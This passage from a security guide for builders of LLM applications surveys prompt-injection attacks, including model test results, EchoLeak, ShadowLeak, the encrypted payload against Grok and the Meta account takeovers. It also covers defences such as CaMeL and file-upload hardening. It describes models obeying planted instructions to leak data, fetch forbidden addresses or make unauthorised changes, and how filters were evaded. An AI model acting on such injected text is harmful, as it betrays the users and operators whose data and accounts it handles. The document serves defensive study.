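- **Unauthorised change:** the attacker has the assistant open an address that deletes a user or an event, and the assistant confirms the deletion.
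- **Blind request:** the assistant opens an address that makes such a change but returns an empty page, so the attacker gets no description of what happened.
- **Planted review:** the attacker posts a review containing an instruction, and the assistant reads it when an innocent user asks what people thought of the concert.

In April 2026 they ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant fetched the address and repeated the result to the user. For blind requests, the server's log had to show the request instead. They also tested a version whose system prompt listed the permitted addresses and events and told the model to refuse anything else. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten, and only the last column shows results with these written restrictions.

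| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Unauthorised change | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
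| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of model made a large difference, even though the application was identical throughout. Llama 3.3 70B failed every trial of the four direct attacks, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed none. For the other models, the result in one scenario was a poor predictor of the result in another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview never probed a port but made the unauthorised change in all ten trials. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 obeyed most direct requests but ignored the planted review. GPT-oss 120B never leaked user records when the attacker asked directly, but it obeyed the review half the time, a weakness that a builder who tested only the chat box would have missed.

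The written restrictions stopped every direct attack on all seven models. With the restrictions in place, the planted review's successes fell from five to none against GPT-oss but rose from six to ten against Llama. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the restrictions amplified the attack on Llama, but their design can't establish this because they also changed the review for the restricted version, adding a fake policy update that claimed the administration page was now on the permitted list. The new wording could have caused the extra successes. The result still shows that a written list of permitted addresses doesn't by itself prevent a model from fetching others, since Llama fetched a forbidden address every time.

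The ten trials ran in sequence within one conversation, so the model's earlier answers were part of the prompt for later ones. Claude's refusals to probe ports shrank from long explanations to almost single words. A model that has already complied once may also be more likely to comply again. Ten such trials therefore provide less information than ten separate conversations, which would still be a small sample. A model that gave in a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten trials, even if they were independent.

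Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also didn't optimise their attacks for each model. They noticed that simple commands to ignore previous instructions no longer worked reliably on the newer models, but they didn't develop stronger attacks. The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore show only that these models resisted these particular messages, and a determined attacker would try others.

### Demonstrations on products in use

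Researchers have carried out similar attacks on widely used products. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and files. The flaw, called EchoLeak, let a single email make Copilot leak confidential data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*.

The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with no attachment. Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injections, but the researchers got past it by phrasing the email's instructions as a request to the human recipient. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, it places confidential details inside the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software normally removed external links, but it missed a less common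 way of writing them. The chat window then tries to load the image without the employee clicking anything, which sends the details along with the request. A list of approved sites should have blocked this, but the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list.

Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure that June, and reported no known exploitation against customers. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first prompt injection used to steal data from a live product, but the only known theft was the researchers' own test.

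Researchers have since found other ways to steal data through Microsoft's assistants. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without approval. When the user opened one of those emails, images in it could send data to an attacker. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (Expert Insights, 2026) describes an attack that combined a prompt injection with two older kinds of web flaw to steal emails, security codes and files. The security company Varonis called it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click a link. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too.

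A builder may not be able to detect such a leak from its own systems. In 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, when connected to Gmail, search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker. OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request, so it might never appear in the logs of the user's browser or the employer's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the flaw, known as ShadowLeak, could be exploited from at least June until it was fixed in early August, and that there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

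Adversa AI's attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, uses the same encryption technique as its attack on Gemini, but delivers the instructions through a web page. The user asks Grok to summarise the page, which contains encrypted text and the means to decrypt it. A filter that scans the page can't read the encrypted instructions, but Grok decrypts them in its code-execution tool and follows them. Grok then opens a web address containing the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt from the conversation. The user sees no warning or request for confirmation.

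Adversa AI argues that the attack works partly because a model treats its own tool's output as more credible than a fetched page. But it does not report testing the same instructions in plain text, and it leaves open whether a simpler encoding would also have worked. The company reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. It published its account the next day but withheld the working payload, which protects users but makes the finding harder for others to check. Adversa AI sells a product that it says blocks this attack on coding agents.

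### Attacks by criminals

Evidence of criminal use is thinner, and much of it shows attempts but not losses. In April 2026 Google and the security company Forcepoint both published evidence of injections on live web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint's examples, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, include a request for a secret API key and full instructions for an agent to make a $5,000 payment through PayPal. The pages are not evidence that any agent followed the instructions.

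Criminals can also buy software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found subscriptions on underground forums starting at about $150 a month. A calendar invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant that summarises the week may read it without the victim doing anything. The tools are still experimental, and Proofpoint doubts that an assistant would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It notes that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers, and suggests that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people works so well.

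Some phishing emails now try to deceive both the recipient and their AI assistant. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda analysed a campaign whose emails looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the emails also contained hidden instructions, which could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent in its inbox summary if the recipient had overlooked it. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to add a fake task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

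Cor E reports in *The $200K Morse Code Heist* that on 4 May 2026 an attacker stole nearly $200,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok by posting a reply in Morse code on the social network X. Bankrbot, an automated account that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, managed the wallet. This is a developer's secondhand account, so it is less certain than the Microsoft cases.

In the best-documented criminal attack, hackers took over Instagram accounts by making a plain request to Meta's AI support assistant, which had the power to help people recover their accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video that hackers posted on the messaging service Telegram showed the method. The attacker used an internet connection that appeared to be near the victim's home town, started a password reset and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent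 a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to reset the password. Hackers defaced the Obama White House's account and seized short account names with a claimed resale value of more than half a million dollars.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) confirms that outsiders exploited a vulnerability in the recovery system, which the company discovered on 31 May. A filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks earlier, and reports that it affected 20,225 people. Fewer accounts may have been hijacked, because SecurityWeek reports that Meta's count could include some owners who reset their own passwords.

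In a letter quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), Meta said the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in separate code that failed to verify the email address properly. If so, the attackers exploited a missing ownership check, as with the order-number chatbot. The hackers said their method failed on any account with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

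## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

No known defence reliably prevents crafted text from manipulating a language model, so a builder also has to limit what a manipulated model can do. According to David C, an injection could at worst let an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the insurer's claims assistant, that includes reading policies, approving payments and writing in claim files. The most dependable limits are in ordinary software outside the model, because they apply no matter what text the model produces.

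### Defences from the prompt to the human reviewer

The table lists the common defences, starting with those that depend most on the model's cooperation.

| Defence | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Accidental misuse and crude attacks | The model follows the attacker's text instead |
| Marking untrusted text | Planted instructions from attackers who don't expect the marking | The model sees the marks but may ignore them |
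| Models trained to resist injection | Attacks that resemble the training examples | Attackers find wording that the training didn't cover |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Known or obvious attacks | The attack reads like ordinary business text |
| Checks in application code | Any action that breaks a rule in the code | The harmful action is within the rules, or the developer forgot a check |
| Network limits | Connections to forbidden destinations | Data leaves through a permitted channel |
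| Human approval | Actions that an attentive reviewer recognises as wrong | Reviewers get tired, or can't see what an action really contains |

Written instructions are the weakest defence. In the TicketOracle tests, one model fetched a forbidden address in all ten trials despite a written list of permitted ones.

A builder can mark untrusted text by putting delimiters around it or encoding it. Another technique repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that defeated repetition by presenting the malicious task as a step the user's request required. Repeating the request didn't help because the model treated the malicious task as part of it.

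Most filters are small models that classify text as safe or unsafe. An attacker can get past them by making an instruction look routine. For example, Nasr and colleagues generated an injection phrased as a company rule about deleting a tracking file whenever someone moves a meeting. Filters that block particular phrases are weaker still because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword an attack.

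An output filter can also be ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine combinations of defences against more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from the model and adapted to its replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held, application code that checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works for a password or key whose exact text the builder knows, although keeping those out of the prompt altogether is safer. It is much harder to write code that recognises every possible description of a stranger's household.

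Human approval can stop a manipulated model's actions only if the reviewer notices the problem. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden in an email draft as non-printing characters. The paper also advises against exempting actions from approval because they seem safe, such as emails to colleagues, since a manipulated assistant could ask a colleague to ignore a security alert. To avoid overloading reviewers, the insurer should require approval only for the few actions that matter most. The approval screen should take the amount and recipient from the tool call, because a manipulated model could write a misleading summary.

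### How published defences fare against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can use an adaptive attack, designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published results of adaptive attacks on 12 defences. In most of these attacks, software proposed an input, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write better inputs. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

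The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it each let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The attack software got past it 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with that information. On a selected subset of scenarios, the software succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded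 in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker generous resources. Their attack software could, for example, see a filter's confidence score, which someone planting a product review normally couldn't. The results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how many resources it would take. None of the 12 defences restricted the model's actions from outside.

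Research in 2026 found that much weaker attackers can also get past defences. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave an attacking model six rounds to rewrite each injection and told it only how often each version worked. With an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard defence stopped every fixed attack, but the rewritten ones succeeded 28.0% of the time. PIGuard also reduced the assistant's ability to complete ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless content that the assistant needed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on a small open-weight model. On average, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%.

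The user's request matters too. The rewritten injections got past PIGuard in 22 of 127 cases when users specified the action and all its details, but succeeded in 13 of 24 when users told the assistant to do whatever a file or web page instructed. The second group is small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that an injected instruction doesn't look out of place when the user has asked the assistant to follow instructions. A builder can avoid some of this risk by not offering features such as "do everything on this list".

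Defenders of filters and resistant models reply that even a partial defence forces attackers to put in more effort. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker used the full query budget.

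The value of a partial defence depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A defence that reduces an attack's chance of success from 50% to 1% per attempt will usually stop someone who tries once, but someone who tries 300 times still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Builders should therefore combine partial defences with limits on repeated attempts and alerts when attempts fail. These measures are less effective against an attacker who rents the same hosted model and practises outside the product, where the builder cannot limit or detect the attempts.

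### Matching privilege to whoever wrote the content

David C recommends giving a model no more privilege than the person whose content it is processing. The rule comes from a discussion between software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

A model should have only the privileges shared by everyone whose text is in its prompt. At an insurer, for example, a claimant may view their own policy and submit a claim, so a model that reads only the claimant's message may do the same. A repairer has no account with the insurer, so once the model has read the repairer's invoice, it should be unable to look up policies or approve payments.

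This rule would make the claims assistant useless if it were a single model, because it has to both read the invoice and act on the claim. The insurer can solve this by dividing the work so that one component reads the invoice but can't act on the claim, and another acts on the claim without receiving the invoice's text.

A necessary first step is to give an assistant the permissions of the logged-in user, not those of a powerful service account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that books appointments. With only the user's permissions, it can't reveal a colleague's private calendar to a curious user. But a stranger can still put a prompt injection in a calendar invitation, and the assistant may then act with all of the user's permissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the application hide event descriptions from the assistant when it only needs to find a free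 time slot.

Builders can also use Meta's "Rule of Two" as a quick test. It builds on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Without human approval, an assistant should have at most two of these in one session. The security researcher Ariel Fogel considers this a useful rule of thumb but warns that some attacks need only two of the three (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). For example, a claims assistant with no access to private data could still pay a forged invoice.

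### Controls in application code

The application can enforce limits when it turns the model's output into an action. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend treating every value from the model as untrusted input and checking it before use.

The application should build each request itself from validated identifiers. In a safer version of TicketOracle, the model would supply only a concert's identifier instead of a complete web address. The code would check that the concert exists and insert the identifier into a fixed address, so no injection could change the destination. Some products have to fetch addresses that a user or model chooses. Their code should convert each address to a standard form before checking it, because attackers can write the same address in several ways. It should also check redirects, since a permitted site can forward a request to a forbidden one.

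A valid identifier may belong to someone else, so the application must also check who owns each record. The online shop's code should take the customer's identity from the login and search only that customer's orders, so that a stranger's order number returns nothing. Ownership checks don't prevent a leak when a malicious review manipulates an assistant working for a genuine customer, because the customer owns the records that the assistant reads and passes on.

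Products that let the model write database queries need limits in the database itself. The builder can run these queries under a read-only role, which can't change or delete records, and restrict that role to certain tables. The application can also analyse the structure of each query and reject forbidden operations before running it. But a manipulated model can still leak anything the role can read. To protect other customers' data, the builder can limit the role to a view (a virtual table) that contains only the logged-in customer's rows.

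Before displaying the model's output, the application should encode it so that the browser shows any code as text instead of running it. The correct encoding depends on whether the output appears in the body of a page, in a link or somewhere else. A template engine should receive the output as a value to insert and never as the template itself. An XML parser should be set not to load external files. Encoding alone won't stop a leak like EchoLeak, in which the address of an image carried the stolen data. The chat window should therefore load images only from a few approved addresses, and the builder should check that none of them can forward requests elsewhere.

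The server should block outgoing connections by default and allow only the destinations the product needs. This stops a manipulated tool from reaching private network addresses and cloud metadata services, which can hand out credentials to programs on the server. Administration services should also require a login instead of giving access to every program on the same machine. An attacker may still use a permitted channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a product allowed to send email can leak data in a plausible-looking message. The server's network rules also don't apply to the customer's browser, which makes its own connections.

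According to Poireault, Fogel adds that lists of permitted commands have made some attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already approved. A builder who permits a command should also restrict the values the model can pass to it.

### Design patterns that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an assistant around these limits. They start from the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any consequential action once a model has read it.

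| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Make it pick the wrong permitted action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number; code or another model combines the answers | Falsify the answer about their own document |
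| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text; software stores the results in variables that the planning model can't read | Falsify the contents of those variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | Influence the step that came before the removal |

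The online shop could use map-reduce to summarise kettle reviews. A model without tools would read each review separately and choose from fixed labels such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary code would then count the labels. A review containing an injection could get every favourable label for its own kettle, but so could an enthusiastic fake review without one. The injection couldn't affect how the shop treats other reviews or products.

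Context minimisation is a defence against malicious users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database search for current offers. The application then deletes the customer's message, so the instruction is not in the model's input when it writes the quote.

These patterns all sacrifice flexibility. An action selector can't handle a request that its designers didn't foresee, and a fixed plan can't change when a document contains something unexpected. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building assistants for specific tasks, because they think general-purpose assistants based on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They justify the designs in their ten case studies by reasoning and didn't measure how well those designs withstand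 attacks.

### How CaMeL works and what it costs

CaMeL is the best-known implementation of the code-then-execute pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose one of the insurer's claims handlers asks an assistant to find the total on a repairer's invoice and email it to the claimant. CaMeL would process the request as follows:

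1. A planning model receives the handler's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the invoice, extracts the total and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the invoice's text in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. The program passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model finds the total and returns it as a value.
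4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. It attaches the same information to anything the program computes from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this information against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

A hidden instruction in the invoice might make the quarantined model return a false total, but it can't add a tool call to the program. If the program contains alternative steps, the false total might also affect which one runs.

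CaMeL assumes that the user is trustworthy. This is reasonable when the user is a claims handler, but a claimant who typed an injection into the public assistant would be instructing the planning model directly. A customer-facing product therefore still needs ownership checks and payment limits in its code.

Researchers often test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an assistant everyday tasks and plants injections in the content it reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in early tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks and the assistant completed about as many tasks as before. Later tests support the security claim but show a larger drop in completed tasks. Ma and colleagues tried fixed and rewritten injections on five models protected by CaMeL. None succeeded in the banking or Slack tasks, and at most about 5% succeeded in the travel tasks. But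 four of the five models completed fewer ordinary tasks with CaMeL than with any of the other nine defences. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the assistant completed 40 of 57 tasks without a defence and 23 with CaMeL. Most of the loss came from the Slack tasks, where the number completed fell from 20 of 21 to 5, while the travel tasks were unaffected.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the program's steps were fixed before it had received any data. An ordinary assistant can call another tool when it finds it needs one, while CaMeL can only follow steps that its planning model anticipated. In some cases a component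 returned data for the wrong machine or dates, and the program continued without detecting the error.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for products in which a coordinating agent delegates work to several others. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of this improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which attacks succeeded 36.1% and 24.6% of the time without CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the attacks didn't adapt to that model.

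The attacks that still succeeded exploited the way agents pass messages to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent put the summary, which contained an injection from the database, into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in those instructions as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent was running CaMeL correctly, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, after which no attack in their tests succeeded.

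CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because each task may require the system to write a program, correct errors and make extra calls to the quarantined model. One lighter design, ROPE, accepts a sensitive value in a tool call only if the value traces back to the user. In tests by Ma and colleagues, ROPE reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points on three of the models, but by about 16 points on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Rewritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded about 4% of the time. Several of the researchers who ran these tests also created ROPE.

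Controls of this kind don't suit every product. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two of them, including one modelled on CaMeL, for assistants that run shell commands, and neither clearly reduced the attack success rate. This is probably because a shell command can do almost anything, so limiting which tools the assistant may call restricts very little. The results apply only to these two adaptations, but they give builders reason to be wary of relying on an outer layer to contain an assistant that has a general-purpose shell. Meta SecAlign did reduce successful attacks in the same study, although Nasr and colleagues had already broken it with adaptive attacks.

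### One malicious invoice in two designs

Suppose a dishonest repairer gives a claimant a PDF invoice for 300 euros that contains hidden text. The text instructs the assistant to look up other customers' policies, pay 499 euros to the repairer's account and display an image whose web address contains the policy details. The claimant uploads the invoice without noticing it. The table shows how the insurer's original assistant and a protected version each handle the invoice.

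| Stage | Unprotected design | Protected design |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | The application puts all the text, including the hidden part, before a model that has tools | A parser in a sandbox extracts the text; a model without tools reads it and returns only a date, an amount and a type of repair |
| Choosing actions | The model follows the hidden text and issues the attacker's tool calls | The model with tools receives only those three values, after the code has checked their format |
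| Looking up the policy | The database returns any policy that the model requests | The code takes the claimant's identity from the login and returns only their policy |
| Paying | The payment function sends 499 euros to the account number in the tool call | The code checks the cover and the payment limits, then pays the claimant's account on record |
| Replying | The claimant's browser loads the image and sends strangers' policy details to the repairer | The chat window displays the reply as plain text and loads no outside images |

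Even in the protected design, the hidden text can make the first model report 499 euros instead of 300. The claimant would receive the extra money, and the repairer would have to persuade them to hand it over. A repairer could attempt the same fraud by printing 499 on the invoice, so the insurer can use its existing checks for inflated bills.

Each control also limits the damage if another fails. If a developer later mistakenly passed the full invoice to the model that has tools, the lookup would still return only the claimant's policy, and the payment would still go to the account on record.

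The insurer loses some convenience. If the repairer writes on the invoice that half the work is unfinished, the protected assistant will miss it, because the note is not a date, an amount or a type of repair. The insurer could add a yes-or-no field for whether the work is complete, or have a handler read the invoices for larger repairs.

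## Handling files that users upload

The insurer's protected design sends each invoice to a parser in a sandbox, but the application first receives, names and stores the file, and a claims handler may later download it. A malicious file can do damage at any of these points, sometimes without involving the model.

### Four harms, and what a malware scan catches

| Harm | Example at the insurer | What a malware scan does |
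|---|---|---|
| The file compromises the server | A PDF exploits a flaw in the parser and runs the attacker's code | Catches known exploits, but misses new ones and harmless-looking files saved in a dangerous place |
| The file infects someone who downloads it | A handler opens an invoice that installs malware on an office computer | Catches known malware |
| The file carries hidden instructions | An invoice tells the model to report a higher amount | Almost nothing |
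| The file exhausts storage or computing power | A small file unpacks to many gigabytes | Little, and the scanner itself may run out of memory |

Malware scanners mostly look for patterns from known malware. OWASP Cornucopia's *File Storage*, which reproduces part of OWASP's verification standard for applications, calls for antivirus scans to stop "known malicious content". A scanner is unlikely to flag an instruction to an AI model hidden in a file, because the instruction is ordinary text. The same is true of a login key, but an attacker who can save one in the right folder on a server can then log in.

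The insurer should also be careful about where it scans uploaded files. Claimants' invoices contain addresses and bank details, and OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* warns that public scanning services can leak data.

### Receiving the file

OWASP recommends accepting uploads only from authorised users and only in the formats the business needs. The insurer needs photos and PDFs, so it can refuse everything else, including ZIP archives, which can hold files of any type. The application should check the extension after decoding the file name, because attackers can disguise an extension with encoded characters or add a second one. The sender can set the content type to anything and can easily fake the opening bytes that identify a format, so the application can't rely on either. Checking both is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches honest mistakes.

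A size limit fails if the application relies on the size the sender declares. LobeChat, an open-source chat application, had this flaw in its feature for uploading documents for the model to consult. The browser sent the file's name and size, and the server used both without checking them. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *LobeHub Vulnerable to Improper Authorization in Presigned Upload* (2026), a user could upload a 1 GB file and declare it as 10 MB. At that ratio, a user with a 5 GB allowance could store 500 GB, and the operator would pay for the difference. A false name could also create files in unintended places. The advisory warns that excess uploads could overload backups and malware scanning.

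An attacker needed only an ordinary account to exploit the LobeChat flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-23835. Version 1.143.3 fixes it. Builders can avoid the same mistake by having the server measure the size of each file after storing it.

Even a correct file size can mislead, because many formats are compressed. The usual ZIP method can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB upload can unpack to about 10 GB. Word and Excel files are ZIP archives, so OWASP Cornucopia includes Word files among those an application should check for unpacked size and number of files before unpacking. Images also need a limit on their dimensions. A single-colour image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels makes a small file, but at four bytes per pixel it needs 3.6 GB of memory to open. The UK Department for Education's security standard also requires a storage limit for each user, which stops someone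 from filling the disk with many files of a permitted size.

### Naming and storing the file

The application should give each file a random name and keep the original name only as a label in a database. Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface for language models, instead added the sender's unchecked file name to the path of its upload folder. This allowed an attack called path traversal. Certain characters in a path mean "go up one folder", so an attacker could choose a file name that saved the file outside the upload folder, anywhere the web server's account could write.

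Researchers at the security company KoreLogic found a flaw that could let an attacker plant a model file that runs code when loaded, or a key that lets the attacker log in to the server remotely (*KL-001-2024-006*, 2024).

The same flaw now has the number CVE-2026-44566. The affected code requires a login, and KoreLogic's test used a logged-in user's token, but the GitHub Advisory Database's *Open WebUI Vulnerable to Arbitrary File Upload and Path Traversal* (2026) scores the severity as if the attacker needed no account. Where registration was open, anyone could create an account and exploit the flaw, while a company's internal installation was exposed mainly to its own staff and to people with stolen logins.

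The "2026" in the number is also misleading, because KoreLogic reported the flaw in March 2024 and published it that August as CVE-2024-6707. KoreLogic says the flaw was fixed in version 0.1.117, released in April 2024, while the 2026 record lists version 0.1.124.

Builders should go further and install Open WebUI 0.6.10 or later, because the feature for uploading model files had the same mistake. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Open WebUI Arbitrary File Write, Delete via Path Traversal* (2026) lists every version up to 0.6.9 as affected. The feature deleted each file after passing it on, so an attacker could overwrite and then delete any file that the server's account controlled. The recommended fix is one line of code that keeps only the last part of the file name. A developer who fixes an upload flaw should check every other feature that writes files for the same code.

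Where the application stores a file matters as much as the file's name. OWASP recommends storing uploads on a separate computer or, failing that, in a folder outside the web root, the part of the disk that the web server publishes. AI Engine, a WordPress plugin that adds a chatbot to a website, shows the danger of leaving uploads inside the web root. According to *CVE-2026-1400 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could upload an image and then use the plugin's metadata function to rename it as a PHP file, a type of program that WordPress servers run. Code hidden in the image would do nothing until the file was renamed, but could run after that.

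The flaw arose because the renaming function didn't check the file type. The attacker needed at least Editor access, which WordPress gives to people who manage a site's content. Editors are usually trusted, but their role shouldn't let them run programs on the server, and a criminal might have stolen an Editor's password. Version 3.3.3 fixes the flaw, according to WPScan's *AI Engine < 3.3.3* (2026). It would also have helped if the application had decoded each image and saved it again, which destroys code hidden in it, or had stored uploads where the server never runs programs.

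These are old web flaws in new products. NVD's *CVE-2026-44566* (2026) classes the Open WebUI flaw as path traversal and unrestricted upload of dangerous file types, neither of which involves language models. Such flaws also recur within the same product. Wordfence's *AI Engine* (2026) lists a 2025 flaw that let Subscribers, the lowest WordPress role, upload arbitrary files, and another that let people read and delete users' uploaded files without logging in. In June 2026, WPScan's *AI Engine < 3.5.5* (2026) reported that the plugin was again using a file name without checking it. Before adopting a component like this, a builder should review its past flaws and decide who will install future fixes.

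### Parsing the file and putting it before the model

Parsers are complicated programs that have to read whatever an attacker has written. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park describes uploading an Excel file to ChatGPT in June 2024. The file contained a crafted hyperlink that made the parsing code fail, and the sandbox sent the next server an error in an unexpected format. The user saw only a generic message. By December 2024, ChatGPT handled the same file properly.

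Park calls this a vulnerability, although the test caused an error rather than a theft. It is still a useful warning, because the failure spread from the sandbox to a server outside it. The application should check the parser's output as strictly as its input. If the insurer's parser is supposed to return text of at most 20,000 characters, the application should reject anything else and log the error. The parser should also have time and memory limits and receive security updates as soon as they are released.

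Hidden instructions in a file may take effect once the application passes the file's text or image to the model. The earlier file checks will not have removed them, so the limits on lookups and payments have to contain the damage. The application should also limit how much text it passes on. At roughly four characters per token, 10 MB of plain text could add about 2.5 million tokens to every question about the document.

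Adding uploads to a shared retrieval store creates a longer-lasting problem, because the model can then receive one customer's file when answering another customer. The insurer should keep each claimant's documents in a separate collection that the application searches only for that claim.

### What a code-execution sandbox must isolate

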